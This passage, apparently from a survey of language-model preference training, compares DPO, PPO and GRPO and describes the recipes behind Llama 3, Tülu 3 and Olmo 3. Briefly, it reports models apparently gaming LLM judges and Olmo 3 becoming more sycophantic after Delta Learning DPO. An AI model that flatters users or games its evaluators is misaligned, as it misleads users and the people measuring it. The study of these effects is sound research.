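The 2024 comparisons changed both the training algorithm and the source of the answers. In 2025, Lanchantin and colleagues at Meta separated them. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with DPO and varied only how often the model that wrote the answers received the latest weights. They also ran GRPO on the same tasks. For chat, a reward model ranked the answers, and the table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 and scores on Arena-Hard from two judges.

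| Training | AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4 Turbo | AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4o | Arena-Hard, GPT-4 Turbo | Arena-Hard, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 27.3 | 21.3 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.2 | 38.3 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
| DPO, new weights every 10 steps | 81.6 | 59.4 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| DPO, new weights every 5 steps | 78.7 | 60.7 | 58.5 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 83.1 | 60.1 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 75.2 | 55.0 | 59.1 | 54.3 |

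Offline DPO achieved between a quarter and a half of online DPO's improvement, depending on the benchmark and judge. These were favorable conditions for offline training because the starting model had written the answers itself, whereas a group that downloads UltraFeedback trains on answers from other models. The scores should be read with some caution, since an 8B model whose answers beat GPT-4 Turbo's 83% of the time has probably learned to match the judges' preferences as well as to be helpful.

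A program checked the math answers, so no judge could distort the results. On Math500, a set of 500 competition problems, the starting model scored 47.4% and offline DPO scored 53.7%. Updating the answer-writing model every 100 steps raised DPO's score to 58.9%, and fully online DPO and GRPO scored between 58% and 59%. The standard errors are above 1 point, so these three scores are too close to distinguish. Generating answers in large batches is easier to organize than generating them at every step, although Lanchantin and colleagues still used 40 H200 GPUs.

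Iterative DPO had failed on code a year earlier in tests by Xu and colleagues. This may be partly because, when their model could not solve a problem, they used a solution from the dataset as the chosen answer, which brought back text the model would not have written. Lanchantin and colleagues skipped such problems.

Other recent comparisons are smaller. In Li's OXRL study, online reinforcement learning also came out ahead, with GRPO scoring 8.9 points higher than offline DPO. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) reports chat scores out of 10 for two 3B models. PPO led DPO by 0.24 on SmolLM, and DPO led PPO by 0.22 on Llama 3.2. Neither method moved either model's score more than 0.15 from where it started, so there was little effect to compare.

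### GRPO with two answers

Wu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *It Takes Two*, argue that GRPO and DPO are closely related, as their subtitle, "Your GRPO Is Secretly DPO", suggests. The relation is easiest to see when each answer is simply right or wrong. Suppose GRPO samples $K$ answers to a problem, of which $m$ are right and $n$ are wrong. Write $s(y) = \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ for the direction that makes an answer more likely. *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) works out the update, leaving aside PPO-style clipping:

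$$g_{\text{GRPO}} = \frac{\sqrt{mn}}{K}\,\big(\bar s_{\text{right}} - \bar s_{\text{wrong}}\big),$$

where the bars are averages over the right and wrong answers. DPO's update for a preference pair is the same kind of contrast between a better and a worse answer, with a different positive weight.

If GRPO learns mainly from the contrast between right and wrong answers, two answers per problem might be enough. When one is right and the other is wrong, their advantages are +1 and −1. Wu and colleagues found that GRPO with two answers per problem matched GRPO with 16 and took over 70% less time to train. That would make online training practical for many more university groups.

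The two-answer version works less well on hard problems. If the model solves a problem 5% of the time, two samples include both right and wrong answers only 9.5% of the time, compared with 56% for 16 samples, although 16 samples take eight times as much generation. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends the two-answer version for problems the model solves 30% to 70% of the time.

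The equivalence concerns what a method does with a given pair of answers, not where the pair comes from. GRPO's answers come from the model being trained, so it resembles online DPO, which agrees with Meta's finding that the two performed alike. The equivalence doesn't make a fixed dataset any better. In *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm*, Yao and colleagues show how methods like GRPO can also learn from older samples, by limiting the size of the updates and choosing the data carefully. It therefore seems more useful to distinguish methods by how recent their answers are than by the name of the algorithm.

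### From 13B to frontier models

Most of these tests used models of 1 to 13 billion parameters, and none compared offline DPO with PPO on chat data above 13B. The APPS results suggest that tests on small models can understate the value of online training. Relative to SFT, PPO changed the score on introductory problems by −0.6 points at 7B, +2.7 at 13B and +5.8 at 34B. A researcher who had only enough compute for the 7B model would have found no reason to use PPO. PPO probably helped larger models more because it learns little from a problem until a sampled program passes the tests, and small models rarely write one.

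Tülu 3 shows the opposite trend, with RLVR raising the average score by 0.4 points at 8B and 0.1 at 70B, where the GSM8K score was already 93.5% and did not change. Both trends make sense if online training helps most on problems that a model solves some of the time. A company can keep giving a stronger model harder problems, so its gains may be much larger than those in either study, but experiments at 13B cannot show how much larger.

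The coverage argument does not depend on model size, and the problem may be worse for stronger models. When the Tülu 3 team replaced UltraFeedback with its own preference mix, DPO's average score rose by 1.8 points for the 8B model and 3.3 for the 70B. *Tulu 3* suggests that the 70B gained more because most of UltraFeedback's answers came from models weaker than it.

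## What companies and open projects used to train their models

In 2024, Meta, a leading developer, trained Llama 3 with DPO at 405 billion parameters, almost six times the size of the largest Tülu 2 model. Most academics using DPO trained on a fixed dataset, but Meta kept collecting new answers and labels. From 2025 on, it is more accurate to say that universities studied DPO while leading developers used reinforcement learning, because developers of reasoning models turned mainly to online reinforcement learning.

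### Recipes from 2022 to 2026

Meta has changed its method with each generation of models. For Llama 2-Chat it relied mostly on rejection sampling, in which the model generates several answers to a prompt and is then trained on the one a reward model scores highest. Meta added PPO only after the fourth version, according to *Llama 2* (2023). A year later it used DPO for Llama 3. Its April 2025 announcement of Llama 4 describes a light SFT stage, then online reinforcement learning, then a light DPO stage.

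In October 2026 Meta released Muse Glimmer, a model that runs on a single consumer GPU. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) lists SFT, reinforcement learning and on-policy distillation, but not DPO. In on-policy distillation, the small model writes answers and a larger one supplies its own probabilities for every token.

The Allen Institute for AI has kept DPO but follows it with reinforcement learning, as it did for Tülu 3, OLMo 2 and Olmo 3. For the 1B and 32B versions of OLMo 2, the team used GRPO in this last stage (*2 OLMo 2 Furious*, 2025).

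| Date | Model and developer | Preference method | New answers or labels between rounds | Online reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2022 | InstructGPT, OpenAI | PPO | Some | Yes |
| Jul 2023 | Llama 2-Chat, Meta | Rejection sampling, then PPO | Yes, five rounds | Yes, late in the process |
| Dec 2023 | Mixtral 8x7B Instruct, Mistral AI | DPO | None reported | None reported |
| Jun 2024 | Nemotron-4 340B, NVIDIA | DPO and RPO | Four rounds of training | None reported |
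| Jul 2024 | Llama 3.1, Meta | DPO | Yes, six rounds | No |
| Nov 2024 | Tülu 3, Allen Institute for AI | Length-normalized DPO | One round, with some of the model's own answers | After DPO |
| Jan 2025 | DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek | GRPO | Continuous | Yes |
| Apr 2025 | Llama 4, Meta | Online reinforcement learning and DPO | Continuous in the online stage | Before DPO |
| Apr 2025 | Qwen3, Alibaba | GRPO and a general reinforcement-learning stage | Continuous | Yes |
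| Jul 2025 | SmolLM3, Hugging Face | DPO-type loss | One round | None reported |
| Nov 2025 | LFM2, Liquid AI | Length-normalized DPO | Semi-online | After DPO |
| Nov 2025 | Olmo 3, Allen Institute for AI | DPO | One round | After DPO |
| Dec 2025 | Nemotron 3, NVIDIA | DPO combined with BCO | One offline stage | Yes |
| Aug 2026 | Thomson | DPO | New pairs for a second stage | After DPO |
| Oct 2026 | Apertus 1.5, Swiss universities | DPO | Online pairs, plus offline ones at 70B | Before DPO |
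| Oct 2026 | Muse Glimmer, Meta | Reinforcement learning with reward models | Continuous | Yes |

The table's information on several preference methods comes from Lambert's course and newsletter. The Interconnects newsletter post *frontier model post training* describes RPO as NVIDIA's version of DPO, weighted by a reward model. BCO (Binary Classifier Optimization) learns from single answers labeled good or bad, as KTO does. According to Lambert's summary, NVIDIA combined BCO with DPO for Nemotron 3, using data that a reward model had scored.

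Mixtral's recipe, SFT followed by DPO on a set of preference pairs, is the closest to a typical academic experiment. From 2025 on, almost every developer in the table used online reinforcement learning somewhere, and those that kept DPO mostly used it alongside online reinforcement learning.

Results for the 405-billion-parameter version of Tülu 3 suggest why a project might use both DPO and RLVR. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) reports average scores of 77.5 after SFT, 79.6 after DPO and 80.7 after RLVR. On AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark, DPO raised the length-controlled win rate from 30.4% to 49.8%, and RLVR added less than 2 points. On the MATH benchmark, DPO lowered the score from 63.4% to 59.9%, and RLVR then raised it to 67.3%.

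Two reports from 2026 describe using DPO at different points in training, one before reinforcement learning and the other after it. In *Thomson* (2026), the developers ran DPO first because it "warm-starts the policy at substantially lower cost". Their first DPO stage covered general preferences, and the second covered research tasks and tool use, with up to 64,000 tokens of context. They skipped a separate SFT stage and added SFT to the DPO objective for tasks that needed it.

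*Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) instead used DPO after RLVR. ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre lead the project and train on a national supercomputer with thousands of GPUs. They had enough compute to run online reinforcement learning, and did so, but still chose DPO for preferences. A small compute budget is therefore not the only reason a university project might use DPO.

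### What the largest companies have published

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have described some of their preference training, but not enough to show how they trained their current models. OpenAI reported using PPO to train InstructGPT. In 2022 Anthropic published papers on training assistants with reinforcement learning against a preference model. One of them introduced Constitutional AI, which replaces some human judgments with a model's. Google's reports on its open Gemma models describe reinforcement learning with reward models.

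None of this shows which methods the three companies now use to train their best models. The absence of DPO from their publications isn't evidence either way, because the companies could use it in one of many training stages without mentioning it. Google researchers have published papers on offline methods, but a company can publish a method without ever using it in a product.

According to Lambert and colleagues, as of November 2024 no developer of a top-50 model on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes, had released its data for post-training (the stages after pretraining). The table is therefore weighted toward developers with a policy of openness, many of them well behind the frontier.

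The term "RLHF" adds to the uncertainty, because a company that reports using it may mean PPO, another online algorithm, or any training on human preferences. Lambert, for example, counts Llama 3's DPO rounds as RLHF in his 2024 Interconnects account of industry practice.

### One round of training for Llama 3

Meta's procedure for Llama 3 is the most detailed public example of DPO at a large company. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes six rounds, each with roughly these steps:

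1. Annotators hold conversations with recent versions of the model. At each turn they compare answers from two different versions and rate how much better the preferred one is, on a four-level scale from "marginally better" to "significantly better". They can then edit the preferred answer, which produces a third and better one.
2. The team trains a reward model on all the preference data collected so far, leaving out pairs in which the two answers were similar in quality.
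3. The best current chat model writes between 10 and 30 answers to each prompt, and the reward model selects one.
4. The selected answers go into the SFT data, along with many synthetic examples and a small amount of human-written text. The team trains the pretrained model on this mixture, so what it learned in earlier rounds carries over mainly through the data.
5. DPO follows, using mostly the newest preference pairs. The answers in them come from the best models of the previous rounds, so they resemble what the model now writes.
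6. The team averages the weights of models from runs with different data or settings. The improved models then write answers for the next round, and annotators give them harder prompts.

Meta's DPO step resembled the Zephyr recipe. Meta set $\beta$ to 0.1, as the Zephyr team did, but its learning rate of $10^{-5}$ was 20 times theirs. It also made two changes to the loss.

First, the team excluded formatting tokens, such as the marker that ends an answer. These appear in both the chosen and the rejected answer, so DPO tries to make them more and less likely at the same time. Leaving them in could cause the model to repeat the end of its answer or stop abruptly. Second, the team added an SFT term on the chosen answer, with a weight of 0.2, partly to keep that answer from becoming less probable. Meta credits two earlier papers for this term, including the one that introduced the DPOP variant.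 So at least one idea from research on DPO variants reached a leading developer within months.

### Why Meta chose DPO

Meta also tried online algorithms such as PPO, but found that DPO needed less computing power for large models and performed better, especially on the instruction-following benchmark IFEval. Meta gives no scores for this comparison, and PPO's results depend heavily on tuning, so the finding is hard to weigh against the controlled tests in which PPO outperformed DPO.

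By the earlier arithmetic for full training, PPO with four networks of 405 billion parameters needs about 14.6 TB of memory before activations, or at least 183 GPUs with 80 GB each. DPO needs about half as much memory, 7.3 TB, or 92 GPUs. Meta had thousands of GPUs and could have used either method, but it still counted DPO's lower compute requirement as an advantage, as did researchers with only four GPUs.

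Meta also had organizational reasons for using DPO. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes reinforcement-learning algorithms as often less stable and harder to scale. In Interconnects, Lambert quotes a member of the Llama 3 team who said that the simple loop made results reproducible and let people working on code, mathematics and other areas add data independently. A large team can therefore value DPO's simplicity for reasons mostly unrelated to GPUs.

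### The data loop

Zephyr and Llama 3 used the same basic loss but very different data.

| | Zephyr | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the answers | Four language models per prompt, from a public dataset | Recent versions of Llama 3 |
| Who compared them | GPT-4 | Human annotators |
| Rounds of new data | One | Six |
| Use of a separate reward model | None | Selecting answers for SFT and filtering data |
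| $\beta$ | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Meta got some of the benefit of online training for Llama 3 by having annotators rate the model's new answers in each round, even though every DPO run was offline. If the model had started recommending bleach for wine stains in one round, annotators could have marked those answers down in the next, and the following DPO run would have included pairs that discouraged such advice.

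The correction was slow because the answers used to train Llama 3 came from models at least one full round old. In its later semi-online runs, Meta updated the answer-generating model at least once every 100 steps. Meta has not published a test of DPO without the new data, so the loop's contribution to Llama 3's quality is unknown.

Much of the loop's cost was for human annotators rather than GPUs. Lambert estimated in Interconnects, from the Llama 2 figures and industry rumors, that Meta had probably spent at least $10–20 million on preference data. The estimate is rough, but even a hundredth of it would be a large sum for a university project. Even a group with unlimited free computing time would have had to replace the annotators with a model to copy Meta's procedure.

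Releasing Meta's labels might not have helped much either, because preference data of this kind targets the mistakes of one model. Lambert recalls that a team at Hugging Face, under a small paid contract, once tried and failed to reuse such data for another model.

Lambert noted in 2024 that academics were building online versions of DPO but giving much less attention to the data between rounds. In a company's manual loop, people inspect the new model between rounds, decide where it is weak and order data for those areas. This work is hard to turn into a paper because its results depend on many small decisions about one model. In 2024, academic and industrial practice therefore seem to have differed more in this loop than in the choice between DPO and PPO.

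### Where DPO stands in 2026

Lambert hypothesizes that DPO now comes up so rarely at the frontier because it can produce a solid model but not the best one, and that most large laboratories have the engineers to build alternatives with higher peak performance. Lambert has used DPO in several major open models but is writing from outside the companies in question.

Meta's history fits the explanation. The company chose DPO in 2024 partly because it was simpler, reduced it to a light final stage in 2025 and left it out of Muse Glimmer's recipe in 2026. Muse Glimmer is a small model that learned largely from a bigger one, Muse Spark, so Meta may train its best models differently. But Muse Glimmer's training data included answers from several reinforcement-learning and RLHF runs of Muse Spark.

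Reasoning models probably hastened the change. Their developers need online reinforcement learning to train on problems with checkable answers, so they already have to build fast generation and the rest of the system. Using that system for preferences as well takes much less work than building one just for preferences. In the textbook, Lambert expects this investment to strengthen online methods' advantage. Muse Glimmer's final stage already combines reward models with programs that check answers.

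Olmo 3's figures show how much compute such a system uses. Its reasoning models generate more than 10,000 tokens per answer on average. An early 7B run took 14 days on nine servers, or about 24,000 GPU-hours at eight GPUs per server. After the team improved its software, one pass through the data took seven days on five servers, or about 6,700 GPU-hours, which would still take ten weeks on four GPUs.

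The 32B version of Olmo 3 used 28 servers, 20 of them only to generate answers. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes the team's reinforcement-learning experiments as "long and compute-expensive". Although the team worked at a well-funded nonprofit, it could not test everything it wanted to, and it reused the 7B model's data mixture for the larger model to save time and computing power.

Lambert thinks DPO works best in recipes like Olmo's, which train one model on the outputs of many others. It may help less in recipes described in the lecture as "cleaner". This would help explain why open projects, which depend heavily on other developers' models for data, still use DPO. Nobody has tested the idea directly.

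### Delta Learning

Olmo 3's DPO stage uses a finding from offline research. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) propose that DPO can improve a model even if both answers in each pair are worse than what the model already writes, because the difference between the two answers (the "delta") is what matters.

The team's simplest test counts bold headings. Llama 3.2 3B Instruct normally writes 5.9 per answer, and the team trained it on answers with only two or three.

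| Training | Bold headings per answer |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| SFT on answers with three headings | 4.4 |
| DPO, three headings preferred to two | 81.1 |
| DPO, two different answers with three headings each | 6.1 |
| DPO, two headings preferred to three | 1.1 |

SFT moved the model toward the number of headings in the data. Under DPO, the model learned that more headings were better and kept adding them until almost every word was a heading. Features shared by the two answers, including weaknesses, tend to cancel in the DPO gradient, which can also cause likelihood displacement.

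Geng and colleagues then simplified the Tülu 3 recipe. The original used large models to answer 271,000 prompts and GPT-4o to rate the answers, which cost about $10,000. The final DPO run on the 8B model took only 80 GPU-hours, which would cost a few hundred dollars to rent. In the new version, Qwen 2.5 3B wrote every chosen answer and Qwen 2.5 1.5B wrote every rejected one. The team assumed the larger model's answer was better instead of having the answers rated.

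Generating these answers took about 6% of the original computation. An 8B model trained on them matched Tülu 3's average over 11 benchmarks, although the 3B model was no better than the SFT model it helped train. The chosen answers have to be roughly as good as the starting model's. Beyond that point, the size of the difference between the chosen and rejected answers matters most.

For Olmo 3, the Allen Institute paired answers from Qwen3 32B with answers from Qwen3 0.6B because the usual method needs a varied pool of open reasoning models, and few existed. According to Lambert, Hugging Face independently arrived at the same pairing for SmolLM3.

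On an early 7B checkpoint, further SFT on the chosen answers lowered the average score from 70.3 to 64.5, while DPO on the pairs raised it to 72.9. This is a weaker test of the hypothesis than the Tülu experiment, because Qwen3 32B, which averages 83.2 on the same benchmarks, is much stronger than the model it was used to train. The Olmo team suspects that SFT lowered the score because the model had already trained on better examples.

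DPO also helped the reinforcement learning that followed. In single runs of 1,000 steps, RLVR reached an average score of 71.9 when it started from the SFT model and 74.1 when it started from the DPO model. DPO without RLVR reached 72.7. The two RLVR runs often had similar scores on the tests that RLVR targeted directly, so much of DPO's benefit came from other tasks.

A result from inexpensive offline experiments therefore became part of a full training pipeline that ended in online reinforcement learning. However, this was partly a transfer within one institution, since several of the Delta Learning researchers, including Ivison, worked at the Allen Institute, which also built Olmo 3.

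The shortcut can make a model more sycophantic, which average scores don't reveal. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that Olmo 3 7B went along with what users said more than twice as often after DPO, and that the rate stayed high through RLVR. The DPO data contained 125,000 pairs made by the Delta Learning method, 125,000 judged by GPT-4.1, and 10,000 longer conversations. Training only on the Delta Learning pairs made the model agree more often than training only on the judged pairs. Delta Learning pairs a larger model's responses with a smaller model's, and DPO can amplify the differences in their habits as well as their ability.

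## Whether low cost steered the research

Tight computing budgets probably led many researchers to use DPO in 2023 and 2024, but simple code, ready-made data and the rewards of quick publication also encouraged its use. When a more expensive method became popular in early 2025, university groups adopted it within weeks.

The idea that low cost steered the field combines three claims: budgets ruled out online training, researchers chose DPO for that reason, and the choice took them away from more useful questions. The cost figures only partly support the first claim. A student with four GPUs could not have repeated the long PPO runs some groups published, but could have done short runs on small models. A team based mostly at Tsinghua University ran PPO on models of up to 34 billion parameters in 2024.

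### The reasons researchers gave

Researchers sometimes mention cost when they explain why they used DPO, but rarely as the only reason. Djuhera and colleagues chose it for their comparison of datasets because it was simple and efficient, needed neither a reward model nor "costly policy rollouts", and already had many open datasets. Some of them worked at IBM, which could presumably have paid for PPO, so low cost can attract even researchers who could afford the alternative.

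Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, say that DPO and similar methods are popular because reinforcement learning is hard to tune and takes a lot of computation. They worked at three American universities and were short of computing power themselves, so they tested only three losses and no model above 6.9 billion parameters. Without the compute for more offline runs, they would have had much more trouble doing an equally thorough set of PPO runs.

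Statements that cite computing cost as the reason for choosing a method are still weak evidence of motive. Authors write them after making the choice, partly to satisfy reviewers. Computing cost is a respectable reason to give, so authors may cite it even when they chose the method to meet a deadline.

The best argument in favor of DPO's low compute requirements is that they let more people take part in research. Andrew Ng, a machine-learning researcher and teacher, made this argument in a letter, *Outstanding Research Without Massive Compute*, a few weeks after the NeurIPS conference of December 2023. People often ask whether universities can still do cutting-edge research on language models, and Ng cited DPO as proof that they can, writing that "deep thinking with only modest computational resources can carry you far". Mistral AI was already using the method in Mixtral. Ng also suspected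 that DPO would have attracted much more attention if a large company had published it.

DPO is a good example of what one academic group can do with a mathematical insight and small experiments. It is less informative about the hundred or more papers that followed, because most of them started from someone else's insight.

Lambert calls DPO a breakthrough in making this research accessible. If that is right, DPO is less likely to have diverted people from PPO. Most open "aligned" models in May 2023 had been trained only with SFT, so a student who wrote a DPO paper in 2024 might otherwise have written one about SFT, or not worked on preference training at all.

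### Causes other than computing budgets

DPO would probably have won a large following even if every university had had unlimited GPUs in 2023, because PPO would still have been hard to debug and DPO would still have taken only a few lines of code. Meta had the GPUs, and it gave stability and ease of scaling as reasons for using DPO on Llama 3.

Readily available preference data would have helped DPO too, since only DPO had a public recipe for training a well-known chat model on UltraFeedback overnight. Cheap benchmarks such as AlpacaEval favor DPO less clearly, because researchers can use them just as easily to score a PPO model. These benchmarks help explain why so many people worked on chat models, but not why they chose DPO to train them.

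Publication incentives seem especially important for the variants. Lambert notes that a variant is often a one-line change, and that many papers kept making minor tweaks even though the algorithm matters far less than the base model and the data. A new loss gives a paper a name, a formula and a results table, while a careful study of annotation errors takes longer and is harder to summarize in a title. Low cost strengthens this incentive because a student with four GPUs can try several losses before a deadline, so the effects of budgets and incentives are hard to separate cleanly.

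Company secrecy also limited what academics could study. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) examined 94 NeurIPS papers that presented new models. Academic-only teams released their code 81% of the time. A regression in the paper puts the figure for company-only teams at about 49%, though the estimate is rough because the sample is small. For preference training, the missing information included human labels and the details of each round of data collection, which a professor in 2024 would have had to guess even with a thousand GPUs.

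### What publication statistics can prove

Besiroglu and colleagues also provide the most direct statistics on computing needs and academic participation. They studied the 25 largest machine-learning topics in OpenAlex, a public database of research papers, which together had about 1.2 million publications. For each topic, they counted compute-related words, such as "GPU", "billion" and "expensive", in abstracts from 2012 to 2021. A 10% rise in these words went with a 1.73% fall in the share of papers by academic-only teams. In language modeling, the fall was 2.76%.

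This fits the idea that universities avoid topics they can't afford, but there are other explanations. The academic share of a topic can fall without any academic leaving, if companies publish more. The count of compute-related words also partly reflects who is writing. Over the period, these words became 33.0% more common in company abstracts and only 17.8% more common in academic ones. So if companies enter a topic because it is profitable, the topic gains compute words and its academic share falls, even if computing costs haven't changed anyone's plans. The data also end in 2021, two years before DPO was published.

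The same study has a closer parallel to DPO. In 2018, Google released BERT, a pretrained language model that others could download and study. The number of NeurIPS papers studying BERT and its relatives more than tripled between 2019 and 2021, to 65, or about 3% of the conference's papers. Like Zephyr and UltraFeedback, BERT gave researchers without large clusters something good to work on. But a rise after 2018 was certain, because nobody could have studied BERT before it existed. The count shows that the release attracted research, but it doesn't show which projects people gave up to work on BERT.

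*The De-democratization of AI* (Ahmed and Wahed, 2020) comes closer to a causal test. In 2012 a neural network trained on GPUs won the ImageNet image-recognition contest, and demand for specialized hardware in AI research jumped. The paper treats this as an unexpected shock and uses other computer-science conferences, which the change barely affected, to estimate what would have happened at AI conferences without it. The data cover 171,394 papers from 57 conferences.

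| Group | Papers per AI conference per year, compared with the estimate |
|---|---|
| Large technology companies | +44 |
| Universities ranked 1–50 | +40 |
| Universities ranked 201–300 | −14 |
| Universities ranked 301–500 | −5 |

The comparison is good evidence that the rise of deep learning favored rich institutions, but it can't isolate the role of computing power, since companies also had better data and were hiring professors away from universities. Ahmed and Wahed base their argument about compute on an analysis of the papers' text, and they attribute the gap to compute only "in part".

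Their results are about who publishes, not what people choose to study. If anything, they support Lambert's view, because if expensive methods push less wealthy universities out of a field, a cheap method might let them back in. Researchers could test the effect on topics directly by using a scheme that awards GPU time competitively. They would compare applicants who narrowly won an award with those who narrowly missed it, and count how many in each group went on to study online training.

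### The comparison with GANs

The long list of DPO variants with few clear improvements reminded Li of earlier research on generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network learns to make images and a second tries to tell them from real ones. After the original GAN paper in 2014, researchers proposed one new loss after another. Lucic, Kurach and colleagues at Google Brain then tested seven of them in *Are GANs Created Equal?* (2017).

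They tested each loss with the same network architecture and 100 random combinations of settings on each of four image datasets, then reran the best combination 50 times. Their main measure, the Fréchet Inception Distance, compares the statistics of generated and real images, and lower is better. The table shows four of the seven losses.

| Loss | MNIST (digits) | Fashion-MNIST (clothes) | CIFAR-10 (objects) | CelebA (faces) |
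|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, non-saturating | 6.8 | 26.5 | 58.5 | 55.0 |
| WGAN | 6.7 | 21.5 | 55.2 | 41.3 |
| WGAN GP | 20.3 | 24.5 | 55.8 | 30.0 |
| BEGAN | 13.1 | 22.9 | 71.4 | 38.9 |

Lucic and colleagues found no evidence that any loss consistently beat the original GAN loss. The results in their table are slightly better for the newer losses than that suggests. WGAN matched the original on digits and did better on the other three datasets, by a wide margin on faces. But most of the losses reached similar scores given enough tuning, and a supposedly worse loss with a large tuning budget could beat a better one with a small budget. They concluded that no statistically significant comparison was possible with little computing power.

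That last finding applies directly to DPO. Li's study took about 235 GPU-hours and tested each variant with one combination of settings. The GAN study took 6.85 GPU-years, or about 60,000 GPU-hours, on older and much slower cards. A small group can invent a loss and show that it works once, but finding out whether a dozen losses differ takes far more computing power. Researchers at Google did that work for GANs.

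The GAN episode does not show that low compute requirements cause this pattern, because GAN experiments of this size also needed little compute, which leaves no compute-heavy case for comparison. The search alone involved about 3,200 runs, so the average run can't have taken more than 19 GPU-hours.

GRPO is a better test because it costs more per run than DPO, and researchers have modified it in much the same way. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* argues that three popular methods all adjust the standard deviation of the marks given to a model's answers to one problem. If a fraction $p$ of the answers are right, this standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is also the weight on the contrast between right and wrong answers in the GRPO update given earlier. Leaving aside clipping and length corrections, Dr. GRPO weights the contrast by $p(1-p)$ because it doesn't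 divide by the standard deviation. DAPO discards problems whose answers are all right or all wrong, where the standard deviation is zero.

| Right answers out of 16 | GRPO weight | Dr. GRPO weight |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.43 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.06 |

Dr. GRPO learns relatively less than GRPO from problems that the model almost never solves. This difference is real, but it comes from a small edit to a formula, like the difference between DPO and IPO. Researchers also made many small edits to GRPO, which needs more compute than DPO, so the appeal of a quick, publishable change probably explains the DPO variants better than DPO's low compute needs do.

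### The turn to GRPO and RLVR

Many academics moved from DPO to online training after January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model trained with GRPO. If budgets had been the main constraint, they should have stayed with DPO. *GeometryZero* (June 2025), a paper on geometry problems, describes the research community turning to RLVR, and to GRPO in particular, after R1. Rinesi put GRPO first in *Ten of the ideas, topics, and commonplaces that've been gaining steam*, a May 2025 newsletter about terms on the rise in new papers.

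It is harder to tell how many researchers moved from DPO to reinforcement learning methods such as GRPO. Paper Copilot's *ICLR 2026 Venue Overview* lists the keyword "reinforcement learning" on 1,200 submissions, counting both capitalizations. That is about 6% of the 19,525 submissions that ICLR (2026) reports, but some of them may concern robots or games. Neither GRPO nor DPO is among the eight most common keywords. AI-RADAR's *Trends from the ICLR 2026 conference* says that GRPO appears to have overtaken DPO among the accepted papers, but gives no counts.

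DPO research carried on as well. ICML's *Poster Session* for 2026 includes TokenRatio, another DPO-style loss, which compares answers token by token.

#### Falling cost

Online training became cheaper. GRPO with a program to check answers needs half as much memory as PPO by the earlier calculation, which agrees with the rough figure in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026). This setup also needs no preference labels. *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (2026) describes mathematical correctness as a "free, scalable reward".

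Researchers quickly found ways to run R1-style reinforcement learning on little hardware. *How Difficulty-Aware Staged Reinforcement Learning Enhances LLMs' Reasoning Capabilities* (2025) lists several attempts to replicate R1, including TinyZero from the University of California, Berkeley, which had only 300 lines of core code. Hugging Face released code and data through its Open-R1 project, and the Datawhale community published a tutorial in Chinese. *Tina* (2025) combined LoRA with reinforcement learning on two GPUs. One of its learning-rate experiments cost about $7 for training and $8 for evaluation.

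Larger runs still took a lot of compute. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) collected compute figures for open projects, which ranged from 96 GPU-hours on A40s for one small model to about 1,536 on H100s for a 4-billion-parameter model. Four A40s could finish the smaller run in a day. The larger one would take about a month on four A100s, assuming an H100 is twice as fast as an A100.

Falling costs made the move to GRPO possible, but they can't explain it, because DPO cost even less. In Li's tests, a GRPO run on a 1.5-billion-parameter model used about eight times as much GPU time as a DPO run. *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) presents the sequence from PPO to DPO to GRPO as a steady simplification, with fewer models at each step. This account omits text generation during training, which DPO removed and GRPO brought back.

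#### Disclosure and fashion

The timing suggests that disclosure, rather than low cost, steered the research. DeepSeek published GRPO in February 2024, so academics had the cheaper algorithm for almost a year before the rush. But they lacked public evidence that a simple right-or-wrong reward could produce a strong reasoning model. OpenAI had released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024 without explaining how it worked. In *Why does GRPO work?*, the blogger kalomaze recalls that nobody in academia openly reproduced anything at that level until R1 arrived.

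An early replication from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology applied PPO, an algorithm from 2017, directly to a 7B model, using 8,000 mathematics problems and no reward model. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) reports that the score on the MATH benchmark rose from 52.4% to 77.2%. Some of that gain may come from learning the expected answer format, as it did in Li's experiments. Even so, the team did not need GRPO, so the newer algorithm's savings can't explain why nobody had published such a result a year earlier. Better base models and faster generation software probably helped too.

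Fashion is harder to rule out, because both explanations predict a sudden rush after a famous result. Färber and Tampakis (2023), in *Analyzing the Impact of Companies on AI Research Based on Publications*, found that papers with company authors attract more citations and much more attention online, which fits Ng's suspicion about DPO and may have helped R1. They also cite an earlier study of 10,000 papers, which found that academics took up trending topics about two years later than companies, but the first academic replications of R1 took only weeks. Lambert recalls that working on DPO in 2024 felt as exciting as reinforcement learning did in 2025 and tool use in 2026. People who follow that excitement each year are not choosing what to work on mainly by cost.

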